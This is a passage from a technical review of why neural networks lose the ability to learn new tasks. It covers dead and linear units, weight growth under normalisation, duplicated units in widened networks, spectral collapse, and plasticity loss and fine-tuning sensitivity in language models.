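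| With batch normalisation | Continual ImageNet | None in last hidden layer | −11.0 |
| With capped weights | Rearranged digits | 91.3% of first hidden layer | +3.4 |
| With centring and bias suppression | Rearranged digits | None | −1.7 |

The network with 91.3% of its first layer dead had only about nine live units in that layer, yet it learned new tasks faster than a fresh network. This may be because every task rearranges the pixels, so a first-layer unit that is dead on one task may be active on the next. The network with the low learning rate is a weaker exception. Its average accuracy was only 75%, so it had never learned quickly.

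The average slope can also be misleading. The learned shift in batch normalisation can lower preactivations. When Nakatsuka and Kubo fixed this shift at zero on Continual ImageNet, the average slope in the last hidden layer rose from 0.30 to 0.54, but the loss of plasticity grew from 11.0 to 12.9 points. They conclude that their mechanism does not explain loss of plasticity in networks with batch normalisation.

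### Units that become linear

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* argues that plasticity loss has several independent causes. It cites a 2023 study by Clare Lyle and colleagues, who found that neither the number of dead units nor the size of the weights could explain every case. Preventing one cause can therefore leave a network vulnerable to another.

One of these causes affects units that still have a healthy gradient. A ReLU unit whose preactivations are all positive has a slope of 1 on every input, so it passes the error signal back unchanged, but its output is only a copy of its preactivation. A unit with a smooth activation function is also nearly linear if its preactivations vary very little. The study calls these "zombie units". A network with many of them is close to linear and has trouble fitting complicated labels.

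Shifting a ReLU unit's preactivations down on all inputs can make it dead, and shifting them up can make it linear. When the labels of a small MNIST network changed, the first updates tended to move a unit's preactivation in the same direction on every image. These updates mainly erased the network's confident old predictions, and many units became dead or linear. Later updates differed more between images, and some units recovered. A leaky ReLU unit also becomes linear if its preactivations are nearly all negative.

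### Large regression targets

A network can also lose plasticity on a task that never changes. In another experiment from *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, networks first learned random numerical targets for MNIST images, with the same constant added to every target, and then had to learn new random targets. The larger the constant in the first set, the worse the networks fitted the new targets, even if the constant stayed the same.

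The networks seem to represent the constant along one direction of their features, and the component in that direction becomes much larger than the others. If it is 100 times as large, the condition number for the output weights is about 10,000, because the curvature of a squared loss scales with the square of the features. Gradient descent then adjusts the constant quickly and everything else slowly.

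Reinforcement learning naturally produces such targets. If an agent can earn a reward of 1 at every step and discounts rewards by a factor of γ per step, it has to predict a total of up to 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, this total can reach 100, although the choice of one action may change it by only about 1.

Turning the regression into classification avoids the problem. The network assigns probabilities to a grid of values, and each target is split between the two nearest values. With a grid of whole numbers, a target of 37.3 becomes a probability of 0.7 on 37 and 0.3 on 38. Switching to classification appeared to remove the loss of plasticity completely for an agent with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0, the classification loss made the network too confident, and mixing some uniform probability into the targets helped.

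### The effective learning rate

Layer normalisation keeps a layer's preactivations at a fixed mean and variance. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can also help dead units recover. Changing a dead unit's preactivation changes the mean and variance used to normalise the layer, which changes the outputs of the live units, so a small gradient reaches the dead unit's weights. Adam largely corrects for the size of the gradient, so it can still take a useful step.

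Layer normalisation does not always prevent units from dying. It fixes the mean across the units for each example, so one unit's value can still fall on every example while others rise. In Nakatsuka and Kubo's network with layer normalisation, 83.5% of the units in the last hidden layer were dead after 500 Continual ImageNet tasks, and the network scored 17.8 points lower than a fresh one.

Normalisation also makes training sensitive to the size of the weights. If a layer's weights θ grow by a factor c, its preactivations grow by c and normalisation divides them by c again. Leaving out biases, the loss is therefore unchanged:

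$$L(c\theta)=L(\theta).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

$$c\,\nabla L(c\theta)=\nabla L(\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\nabla L(c\theta)=\frac1c\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

Since only the direction of the weights matters, the useful measure of a step is its length relative to the weights. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, this is

$$\frac{\eta\,\|\nabla L(c\theta)\|}{\|c\theta\|}=\frac1{c^2}\cdot\frac{\eta\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}{\|\theta\|}.$$

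One factor of c comes from the smaller gradient and the other from the larger weights. If the optimiser instead scales every step to a fixed length η, the gradient's size no longer matters and the relative step is

$$\frac{\eta}{\|c\theta\|}=\frac1c\cdot\frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

When the weights grow tenfold, a plain gradient step becomes 100 times smaller relative to the weights, and a normalised step becomes 10 times smaller. The *effective learning rate*, which corrects the learning rate for this effect, is η/‖θ‖² for plain steps and η/‖θ‖ for normalised ones.

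Plain gradient descent makes the weights grow by itself. Scaling θ does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component along θ and every step is at right angles to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\|\theta-\eta\nabla L\|^2=\|\theta\|^2+\eta^2\|\nabla L\|^2,$$

which is larger than ‖θ‖² unless the gradient is zero. The network can still represent every function it could before, and no unit has to die, but training turns the weights more and more slowly.

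Lyle and colleagues tested this by training a small convolutional network with layer normalisation to memorise 500 sets of random labels for CIFAR-10 images, one after another. As the network's weights grew, its gradients shrank and it did worse on later tasks. When they scaled the weights back to their original length after each task, the network kept learning about as well as a fresh one. The rescaling did not change the network's outputs, so it isolates the effective learning rate much as the derivative swap isolates the slope.

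But some decline in the effective learning rate is useful. In many Atari games, agents with weights of fixed length scored worse than agents whose weights could grow. Lowering the learning rate on a schedule closed this gap and gave the best overall results.

### Combining the remedies

The table matches the causes with their remedies.

| Cause | Effect on training | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Preactivations sink | Slopes become small or zero | Centring and bias suppression, kunekune, layer normalisation |
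| Units become linear | Gradient passes, but the network is less nonlinear | Layer normalisation |
| Weights grow in a normalised network | Relative steps shrink | L2 regularisation, rescaling the weights |
| Targets have a large mean | One direction of the features dominates | Classification in place of regression |

Layer normalisation and L2 regularisation complement each other. Under normalisation, growing weights make the training steps smaller, and L2 limits that growth. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* tested the combination in three architectures on 20 successive tasks in which the CIFAR-10 labels or images changed. Accuracy tended to rise from task to task. The combination also helped with photographs of wild animals as the camera locations changed.

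L2 regularisation is less suitable for reinforcement learning, where it interfered with learning on Atari games. Layer normalisation brought modest gains there in agents that already used classification targets. L2 may also have another drawback. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a model with two ReLU units, L2 can pull the units towards becoming duplicates.

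Lyle and colleagues' method, Normalize-and-Project, applies layer normalisation before every activation function and regularly scales the weights back to their initial length. They trained an agent with it on ten Atari games in turn, then repeated the sequence, resetting the optimiser and its learning-rate schedule at each change of game. In the second round, the agent learned about as well as one with fresh weights, while a standard agent did poorly. The method left accuracy on ordinary image classification almost unchanged.

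Nakatsuka and Kubo also got their best results by combining methods. Centring, bias suppression and L2 Init together averaged 93.7% accuracy on Continual ImageNet and 89.4% on the rearranged digits, compared with 89.3% and 88.4% for L2 Init alone. On the digits, though, the combination beat fresh networks trained the same way by only half the margin by which L2 Init beat its own, so its higher accuracy there came from faster learning in general rather than from better-preserved plasticity.

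*SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) identifies another cause, which can occur even if the overall size of the weights stays the same. A weight matrix stretches signals by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. As training continues, a few become much larger than the rest. The error signal is multiplied by the same values as it passes back through the matrix, so it nearly disappears along directions with small singular values, and a new task may depend on those directions.

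Kastner and colleagues tested this by giving networks initial weights with only a few large singular values. The fewer there were, the more steps the networks needed to fit a set of MNIST digits. Limiting only the largest singular value is not enough, because the smallest can still shrink. Their remedy periodically moves all singular values into a fixed range, such as ½ to 2, while keeping the directions the network has learned.

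## Widened networks that cannot use their added units

A unit can have a healthy gradient and still add nothing to a network, if another unit is an exact copy of it. Take two hidden ReLU units that both have incoming weights (1, 0), no bias and an outgoing weight of 0.5. On the input (2, 1) each has a preactivation of 2, so the network outputs 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If the target is 4, the error is −2, and both units get the same gradients:

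$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=(-2)(0.5)(1)\,(2,1)=(-2,-1),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}=(-2)(2)=-4.$$

After one step with a learning rate of 0.05, both have incoming weights (1.1, 0.05) and an outgoing weight of 0.7. They are still identical, and they will stay identical after every later step, whatever the data. Together they compute

$$v\,\sigma(w\cdot x)+v\,\sigma(w\cdot x)=2v\,\sigma(w\cdot x),$$

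which a single unit with an outgoing weight of 2v could do alone.

The equal outgoing weights are essential. With outgoing weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the output is still 2, but the incoming weights move to (1.12, 0.06) and (1.08, 0.04), so the units begin to respond to different inputs. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, that if a copy takes a share α of the original unit's outgoing weights, its incoming weights get α times the original gradient.

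### Doubling a trained network

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, tested whether a network can use copied units. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data, doubled its width by copying every hidden unit, and trained the wide version for another 500 passes. Each unit now had twice as many inputs from the layer below, so they halved those weights to give the wide network the same starting activations and outputs as the original. They also kept training the original for comparison.

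They tracked three quantities:

- The similarity of the copies, measured as $R^2=1-\mathrm{Var(residuals)}/\mathrm{Var(total)}$, where a residual is the difference between a unit's activation and the average of its group of copies. A value of 1 means that the copies are identical. They also applied this measure to the error signals passing backwards.
- The training loss.
- The effective rank of the activations. Copying every unit multiplies all the singular values by √2, which leaves the effective rank unchanged, so a difference from the original network has to come from later training.

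With plain stochastic gradient descent, the copies stayed together and the wide network remained within what the original could compute. It can still train differently from the original, however. In the example above, a single unit with an outgoing weight of 1 would have received the gradient (−4, −2) on its incoming weights, so the pair's incoming weights change half as fast.

Adam did not separate the copies either, whether in a fully connected network or in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. This is because Adam's step sizes depend on past gradients, which are identical for copies. Normalisation alone also did not separate them.

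Random changes that treat the copies differently separated them. Joudaki and colleagues added Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each weight, to the gradient. In the fully connected network, a single noisy step was enough to start the separation, even with noise only 0.01 times the size of the gradient. Dropout also worked, because it often switches off one copy and leaves the other on. The vision transformer left the copied state after a small disturbance but did not move far from it. Joudaki and colleagues leave open whether a network whose copies have been separated this way can find solutions as good as those available from a fresh random start.

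### A set of weights that gradient descent cannot leave

The equations $w_1=w_2$ and $v_1=v_2$ define a flat set in the space of all possible weights, and at every point of this set the gradient is parallel to it. Because the set is flat, a gradient descent step of any finite length that starts in the set stays in it. If the set were curved, like a circle, a step along the tangent would leave it.

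The theorem that Joudaki and colleagues prove covers more than exact copies. Suppose two units in one layer both output h, and they feed two units in the next layer through the weights

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each upper unit receives 0.7h + 0.3h = h, so the upper units also have identical activations, although their weights differ. If both upper units send back the error signal δ, each lower unit receives 0.7δ + 0.3δ = δ. The gradient for each of the four weights is therefore hδ, so all four change by the same amount, and the rows and columns still have equal sums after the step. The theorem requires such equal sums between every pair of groups, and the same activation function within each group.

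This restriction greatly reduces the number of independent directions in which gradient descent can change the weights. Two hidden layers of 256 units have 65,536 weights between them. If each layer consists of 128 copied pairs, gradient descent can change those weights in only 16,384 independent directions, the number of weights between two layers of 128 units.

The theorem also covers dead units, but only under the assumption that they stay dead, and new data or changes in the layers below may revive them. It needs no such assumption for copied units, because they give the same output on any input, so a task switch alone cannot separate them.

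For optimisers that store values from earlier steps, such as Adam, the result also requires those values to be the same for all copies. Ordinary weight decay preserves the symmetry, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor at each step, so sums that were equal stay equal. Joudaki and colleagues name weight decay as a possible exception, and it could break the symmetry if it acted more strongly on some copies than on others, or if Adam rescaled the penalty separately for weights that differ, like the 0.7 and 0.3 above.

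### Widening language models

The problem matters in practice because developers sometimes widen a partly trained language model to save computation. In *SPARKLING*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text), doubled parts of it, and trained it on another 100 billion. The table gives the final training losses. The small model, which they never widened, ended at 2.3673.

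| Part doubled | Plain copying | *SPARKLING* | Wide from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner layers | 2.3276 | 2.3153 | 2.3096 |
| Main hidden layers | 2.3082 | 2.2933 | 2.2795 |
| Both | 2.2615 | 2.2415 | 2.2225 |

Plain copying achieved about 70% of the improvement from training a wide model from the start. If the copies had stayed identical, the widened model could have computed only what the small one could. The copies therefore probably diverged somewhat, although part of the gain might have come from faster learning within the original capacity.

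Yu and colleagues keep Adam's stored values for the original weights, erase them for the copies, and temporarily raise the copies' learning rate. Copying the stored values, or erasing all of them, left the model with a higher loss, as expected from the symmetry argument. *Scaling Smart* (2024) also widens language models by copying, and presents the similarity of the weights during later training as evidence that the models use the added parameters. A common precaution, described in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026), is to add a little Gaussian noise to the new weights.

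### How ordinary training might produce copies

Researchers made the copies deliberately in all these experiments, so the results show that copies can persist, but not that training creates them. The theorem doesn't show this either, because it only establishes that a network already in the set stays there. Whether a network near the set enters it depends on whether small differences between units shrink or grow. Joudaki and colleagues found that their copied states often seem unstable in at least some directions, which is why a little noise is enough to move a network out of them.

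Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, show that the noise of ordinary training can have the opposite effect. Small random batches make the gradient noisy, but exact copies receive the same noise. Near that state, the noise that separates two units is proportional to the difference θ between them. In the simplest case,

$$d\theta=\mu\,\theta\,dt+\zeta\,\theta\,dB,$$

where μ is the rate at which the average gradient drives the units apart, ζ is the strength of the noise and B is a random walk. The units collapse together if μ < ζ²/2, even when μ is positive. To see why, suppose that each step multiplies the difference by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, but one step of each kind multiplies the difference by 0.9, so over many steps it nearly always shrinks. Noise drawn separately for each weight does not vanish when the units are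 equal, so it can push them apart.

Chen and colleagues looked for this collapse in VGG-16 and ResNet-18, two image classifiers whose ReLUs they replaced with GELUs. After training, many layers contained large groups of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct units. In VGG-16, the share of distinct units fell sharply where the number of channels rises from 256 to 512, so the extra width was partly wasted.

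This waste can be useful on a fixed task. Networks that trained longer at a high learning rate had fewer distinct units and were more accurate on new images once the rate was lowered. Chen and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified linear model, in which collapsing to fewer distinct units keeps the network from learning weak patterns in the training data that are mostly noise. They did not test how well the collapsed networks could learn another task.

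Joudaki and colleagues argue that this creates a conflict: the simple, low-rank features that help a network generalise on one task bring it closer to a state in which it cannot learn the next. Late in training, a classifier's features for images of the same class tend to converge, which lowers their rank. For d units with correlations $C_{ij}$, one measure of rank is

$$\mathrm{er}_2(C)=\frac{d^2}{d+\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2}.$$

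Four units have a rank of 4 if they are all uncorrelated, but a rank of 2 if they form two uncorrelated pairs of copies. If preactivations are normally distributed, a nonlinear activation function brings every correlation closer to zero, except correlations of 0, 1 or −1. ReLU, for example, turns a correlation of 0.5 into about 0.43. The rank therefore rises at each activation function unless every pair of units is either uncorrelated or perfectly correlated. Joudaki and colleagues infer that if training keeps the rank low and stable, units must become copies or mirror images of each other.

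The rank inequality is proved, but this inference goes beyond it. The weights between two layers can lower the rank again, so a network could keep a steady low rank even if its units are only partly correlated. The trap also requires matching error signals in addition to perfectly correlated activations.

To see what happens without deliberate copying, Joudaki and colleagues trained four types of network on 40 successive tasks, each with five classes of small photographs. As training accuracy fell, effective rank also fell, the share of dead units rose in the fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, and the share of duplicate units rose in the vision transformer.

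Two units counted as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their activations exceeded 0.95. This is a loose test, because the activations are not centred first. Two unrelated units whose activations each have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 have a cosine similarity of 25/26, or 0.96. Some of the duplicates may therefore be unrelated units that are always active.

In a separate regression task whose inputs changed slowly, wider networks developed more duplicate units. Halfway through, Joudaki and colleagues switched from plain gradient descent to continual backpropagation, which replaces little-used units. The effective rank then rose and the loss fell, so the damage was reversible. Because continual backpropagation replaces both dead and duplicate units, the result does not show which kind caused the damage.

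### Curvature that vanishes before a new task

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) offer a broader explanation in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, based on the curvature of the loss when a new task begins. In a healthy network the loss curves noticeably in many directions, while in *spectral collapse* the curvature is close to zero in all but a few.

Their proof concerns a simplified ReLU network in which only the incoming weights change and each unit's on-off pattern is fixed. The errors on the training examples then split into independent components, and K steps of gradient descent multiply each component by

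$$(1-\eta\lambda)^K,$$

where η is the learning rate and λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix like the one in the convergence proof for wide networks. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a component with λ = 0.69 shrinks to a thousandth of its size, while one with λ = 0.01 keeps 90%. If too much of a new task's error lies in the slow directions, the network cannot learn the task in the time allowed.

This is a weaker obstacle than exact copying, because more training steps eventually remove a slow component but never separate perfect copies. Kastner and colleagues, who study uneven singular values, also prove that learning slows, not that it gets stuck. In a two-layer linear network, their lower bound on the time to learn a new task grows only with the logarithm of the weight matrices' condition number.

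Copied units produce flat directions like those Orhan and Pitkow blamed for slow learning, but these are not harmful in themselves. Sareen and colleagues found that wider networks, which have many flat directions, tend to have smaller condition numbers (excluding those directions) and to converge faster. Those networks start from random weights, so their extra units, unlike copied ones, differ from the start.

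The proof shows that a collapsed spectrum prevents fast learning, but not that training causes the collapse. With a squared loss, the matrix in the simplified network never changes. The evidence for collapse comes from measurements on Continual ImageNet, where an ordinary network still had a broad spectrum at task 100 but had lost most of it by task 1,400. Networks that had more directions with noticeable curvature at the start of a task also tended to reach higher accuracy on it. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their causal claim is empirical.

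They also tested a remedy that adds an L2 penalty to the loss and rewards a high effective rank. It preserved plasticity on Continual ImageNet, digits with rearranged pixels, CIFAR-100 with gradually added classes, and the simulated ant. Rewarding effective rank alone failed on all four, so keeping the features diverse was not enough. L2 alone failed only on Continual ImageNet, where Dohare and colleagues had found it worked. The combined penalty kept the spectrum broad, but L2 also limits the growth of the weights, which can preserve plasticity in other ways.

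## Language models and whether size prevents loss of plasticity

Modern language models already use several remedies for loss of plasticity, including residual connections, layer normalisation and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights, much like L2 regularisation). They are also far larger than most of the networks in the experiments so far. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge tested whether such models still lose plasticity and whether size protects them.

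### Eight languages in rotation

They trained GPT-style transformers, which predict the next token of a text, in eight sizes from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers. With the table, the smallest model has 54 million parameters and the largest 512 million. Each model read 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and then started again with English. The longest runs lasted 48 of these 40-billion-token cycles.

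After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded it, so the main model never learned Vietnamese. They also reset the optimiser at the start of every task, so outdated optimiser values cannot explain a decline.

To measure how well the copy learned, they took the area under its validation-loss curve during the Vietnamese training. The areas they report are around 3, so they are in effect average losses. Suppose one network's loss drops to 3 almost at once, while another's stays at 4 for the first half of the training and then drops to 3. Both finish at the same loss, but their averages are 3 and 3.5. A lower area can therefore mean faster learning, but it can also mean that the model started with a lower loss because the other languages had taught it something useful. The result after cycle k is the percentage change since the first cycle:

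$$100\times\left(\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_k}{\mathrm{AUC}_1}-1\right).$$

This area eventually rose in every model. It rose after the first cycle in the models with 5 and 12 million parameters, but only after the seventh in the one with 83 million. Before the rise, the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese. The area fell by 0.5% in the model with 53 million parameters and by more than 1.5% in the one with 314 million.

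These changes are small, and the language that came just before the probe made a comparable difference. In the smallest model, the area was 1.7% higher after Russian than after English. To estimate when the decline began, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore added probes only after Chinese, German and Russian, which affect Vietnamese similarly, and smoothed the results.

The measure also compares each model only with itself after one cycle, so a model that learns more slowly than it did earlier may still learn faster than a fresh one. If a randomly initialised network had an area of 100, and the trained model had 80 after the first cycle and 81 after the twentieth, the measure would show a loss of plasticity, yet the trained model would still be a much better starting point than the fresh network. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained fresh networks on Vietnamese alone and divided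 the areas by theirs, but they used the ratio to find each curve's lowest point, which is in the same place with or without the division. The rise after that point shows that further training slowed the learning of Vietnamese, but not that a fresh network would have learned it faster, as fresh networks eventually did on Continual ImageNet.

### How the onset depends on size

The onset of plasticity loss is the task at which the smoothed curve reaches its minimum. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to the eight onsets:

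$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269},$$

where T is the number of tasks and P the number of parameters without the token table. Doubling P multiplies T by $2^{0.8269}$, or about 1.77, so a model twice as large keeps its plasticity for less than twice as long.

| Parameters (millions) | Observed onset (tasks) | Onset from the law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 19 |
| 39 | 18 | 25 |
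| 53 | 54 | 32 |
| 83 | 54 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 138 |

The models with 12 million and 53 million parameters are outliers. The 12-million model lasted no longer than a model less than half its size. The 53-million model lasted three times as long as the 39-million model, though it has only about a third more parameters.

The law gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with one billion parameters, and about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens, for one with seven billion. The seven-billion figure is a long extrapolation, since such a model is 22 times the size of the largest one tested, and 9 trillion tokens is about 15 times the latest observed onset.

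Small changes to the fit make a large difference when extrapolating that far. Fitting only the two largest models gives an exponent of 0.59 and an onset of 3.7 trillion tokens at seven billion parameters. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well as the power law and gives 12.6 trillion, although it predicted points left out of the fit much less accurately. The exponent's standard error is 0.10, so with eight points its 95% interval is roughly 0.58 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value at which doubling the size would double the time to onset. The data clearly show that larger models train for longer before losing plasticity, but they are weaker evidence that the benefit of added size diminishes.

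### An unchanging mixture of languages

Abrupt task switches can cause loss of plasticity, but ordinary pretraining doesn't have such switches because developers usually mix their data. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages and ran a Vietnamese probe after every 5 billion tokens. As before, the area fell and then rose, and the rise came later in the larger models.

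The 27-million-parameter model lost its initial gains after 475 billion tokens of mixed data, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. This suggests that mixing delays the loss, but the figures are not quite comparable because the baseline is a probe after 5 billion tokens for the mixed run and after 40 billion for the alternating run.

The data mixture in this test stays the same throughout training, whereas in the simulated ant and slowly changing bits experiments the training data changed even though the task was fixed. However, the largest model tested has 27 million parameters, so applying the result to ordinary pretraining at normal sizes is also an extrapolation.

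### Dormant units, large weights and saturated attention

Inside the models, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found changes like those in smaller networks that had lost plasticity. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in the eighth layer became dormant, meaning that their average activity was at most 1% of the layer's average. In the 106-million-parameter model, nearly 80% of the units in the tenth layer became dormant. These units use GELU, so they may still pass some gradient.

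The attention heads also changed. An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a score, which it computes with its query and key weights. A softmax turns the scores $s_j$ into attention weights that add up to 1,

$$p_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},$$

and the head then averages information from all positions using these weights. Its value weights determine what information it takes from each position.

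A softmax can saturate much as a sigmoid does. If $g_j$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $p_j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=p_j\Big(g_j-\sum_i p_i g_i\Big).$$

Suppose nearly all the attention goes to one position. For every other position, $p_j$ is close to zero, so its score gets almost no gradient, however useful that position would be. For the favoured position, the sum is almost equal to $g_j$, so the bracket is close to zero and the score again gets almost no gradient. With only two positions, the softmax is exactly a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. When the softmax saturates, the query and key weights almost stop learning, but the value weights can still receive a gradient.

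When attention is spread evenly over 2,048 positions, each score also gets a small gradient, because every $p_j$ is about 0.0005. But these small gradients can add up, because the same query and key weights produce all the scores. The more immediate problem is that such a head just averages the text.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured this spread by entropy, $-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$. The highest possible average entropy in their test was 6.92. They called a head "lazy" if its average entropy was above 90% of that maximum, which corresponds to even attention over about 500 positions, and "collapsed" if it was below 10%, which corresponds to even attention over two. A collapsed head can still be very useful, for example if it always attends to the previous token.

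None of the measurements reliably tracked the loss of plasticity:

- The average size of the weights usually grew, which can lower the effective learning rate in a network with layer normalisation. But it fell in the 106-million model between cycles 8 and 20, just as learning began to deteriorate, and it rose in the 53-million model while learning was still improving.
- The share of dormant units stopped rising in the 12-million model after cycle 5, although its ability to learn Vietnamese kept declining.
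- Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million model and less common in the 106-million one. Lazy heads increased before the onset in the 106-million model but after it in the 12-million model.

### Resetting the attention weights

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tested the role of attention more directly by resetting parts of trained models from Pythia, a family of public language models. The experiments concern induction, the skill of continuing a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Induction requires two attention heads in different layers. One attends to the previous token, and the other uses that information to find the earlier occurrence.

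Dong first trained a 70-million-parameter model on plain text and then added passages of repeated tokens, from which it could learn the skill. Without a period of plain text, learning took about 500 steps. After 600 or 1,200 steps of plain text, it took about 1,100 steps. After 3,600 steps of plain text, the model did not learn the skill in another 4,400 steps. Validation loss, the usual measure of progress, did not reveal the problem, since it had meanwhile improved from 5.46 to 1.63.

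During the plain-text training, the heads' attention became more concentrated and its entropy fell by 20%. To find out which weights mattered, Dong gave parts of the model new initial values and repeated the attempt:

| Weights reset | Runs that learned the skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 |
| Query and key weights | 6 of 6 |
| Value and output weights | 0 of 6 |
| All attention weights | 6 of 6 |

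This result fits the softmax explanation well, because only the query and key weights depend on the slope of the softmax for their gradient, and resetting them alone was enough. The reset is stronger evidence than the entropy measurements because it changes the suspected cause and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. However, it also erases whatever those heads had learned to attend to.

The experiment also includes a comparison with a fresh network, which the changes in the Vietnamese probe do not provide. Earlier training left the model less able to learn induction than a random start did. A randomly initialised model that received the repeated passages from the start learned induction in about 700 steps, whereas one that first trained on plain text for more than about 3,000 steps never did.

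Larger models had more time to learn the skill. The deadline was about 3,200 steps at 70 million parameters, more than 6,000 at 160 million and more than 8,000 at 410 million. The last two figures are lower bounds, so they don't show how fast the deadline grows with size. The deadline also depends on the data. A model past its deadline could still learn the skill when repeated passages made up more than about 71% of the training text. These results come from a few runs per condition and cover only one skill, so other abilities may not have a deadline.

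### Overtrained models that fine-tune worse

Developers usually follow pretraining with fine-tuning, a shorter period of training on examples of the behaviour they want. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following and about 2% lower on a set of science questions.

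The decline appeared beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, but OLMo-7B had no decline up to 3 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that both results are consistent with the onsets their law predicts for these sizes. The OLMo-7B result is a weak test of the law, since a model that never lost plasticity would have given the same result. The comparison also assumes that the two studies observed the same failure.

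Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to *progressive sensitivity*, meaning that a given change to a model's weights does more damage the longer the model has trained. They pretrained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to the models trained on more tokens. Beyond some point, this extra harm outweighed the benefit of the additional training, so further training made the noisy models worse overall.

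They also prove that this happens in a two-layer linear network that learns a target's features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the squared error by σ². It also gives the noise another direction in which to do damage, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$, where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. The net change in the loss is

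$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma .$$

If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.1, a feature of strength 1 lowers the error by 1 and adds 0.1 in damage. A feature of strength 0.05 lowers the error by 0.0025 and adds 0.005 in damage, so the noisy network would perform better without it.

### Sensitivity and loss of plasticity

A sensitive model has a different problem from a saturated one. The weights of a saturated network hardly move, whereas in a sensitive model a normal amount of movement destroys earlier abilities. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe the damage with a simple approximation. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by about

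$$\tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa,$$

where κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of Δ. Moving twice as far does four times the damage, and doubling the curvature doubles it. This is forgetting, and too much curvature causes it. The spectral collapse that Prakash and colleagues associate with loss of plasticity is a lack of curvature in the new task's loss. The two conditions concern different losses, so one network could have both.

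Compressing a model provides good evidence that sensitivity is a separate problem from loss of plasticity. Watts and colleagues found that rounding the weights to four bits did more harm after longer pretraining, even though rounding involves no learning. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to work with images, its scores on the image tasks kept improving with longer pretraining, while its scores on some older text tasks fell. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) goes further and describes overtrained models as more plastic, because they learn new features and forget old ones more quickly.

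The two problems also seem to arise under different conditions. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues attribute much of the sensitivity to this decay. In SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, forgetting rose suddenly when the learning rate began to fall. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The models that learned eight languages lost plasticity even though the learning rate stayed constant after each warm-up, so learning-rate decay cannot have caused their loss of plasticity.

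Lowering the learning rate may not explain all of the sensitivity either. In the small models that Springer and colleagues trained, the learning rate always ended at zero, but sensitivity still increased with the number of tokens. However, longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so this result does not fully separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the number of tokens.

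Sensitivity can still make a new task harder to learn. A developer can protect old abilities by fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate, but the model may then not change enough to do the new task well. In Springer and colleagues' small models, fine-tuned performance on two of the classification tasks eventually got worse with longer pretraining, even with the best learning rate. Someone who looked only at the fine-tuned scores could not tell this apart from loss of plasticity, although the two probably have different causes and may need different remedies.

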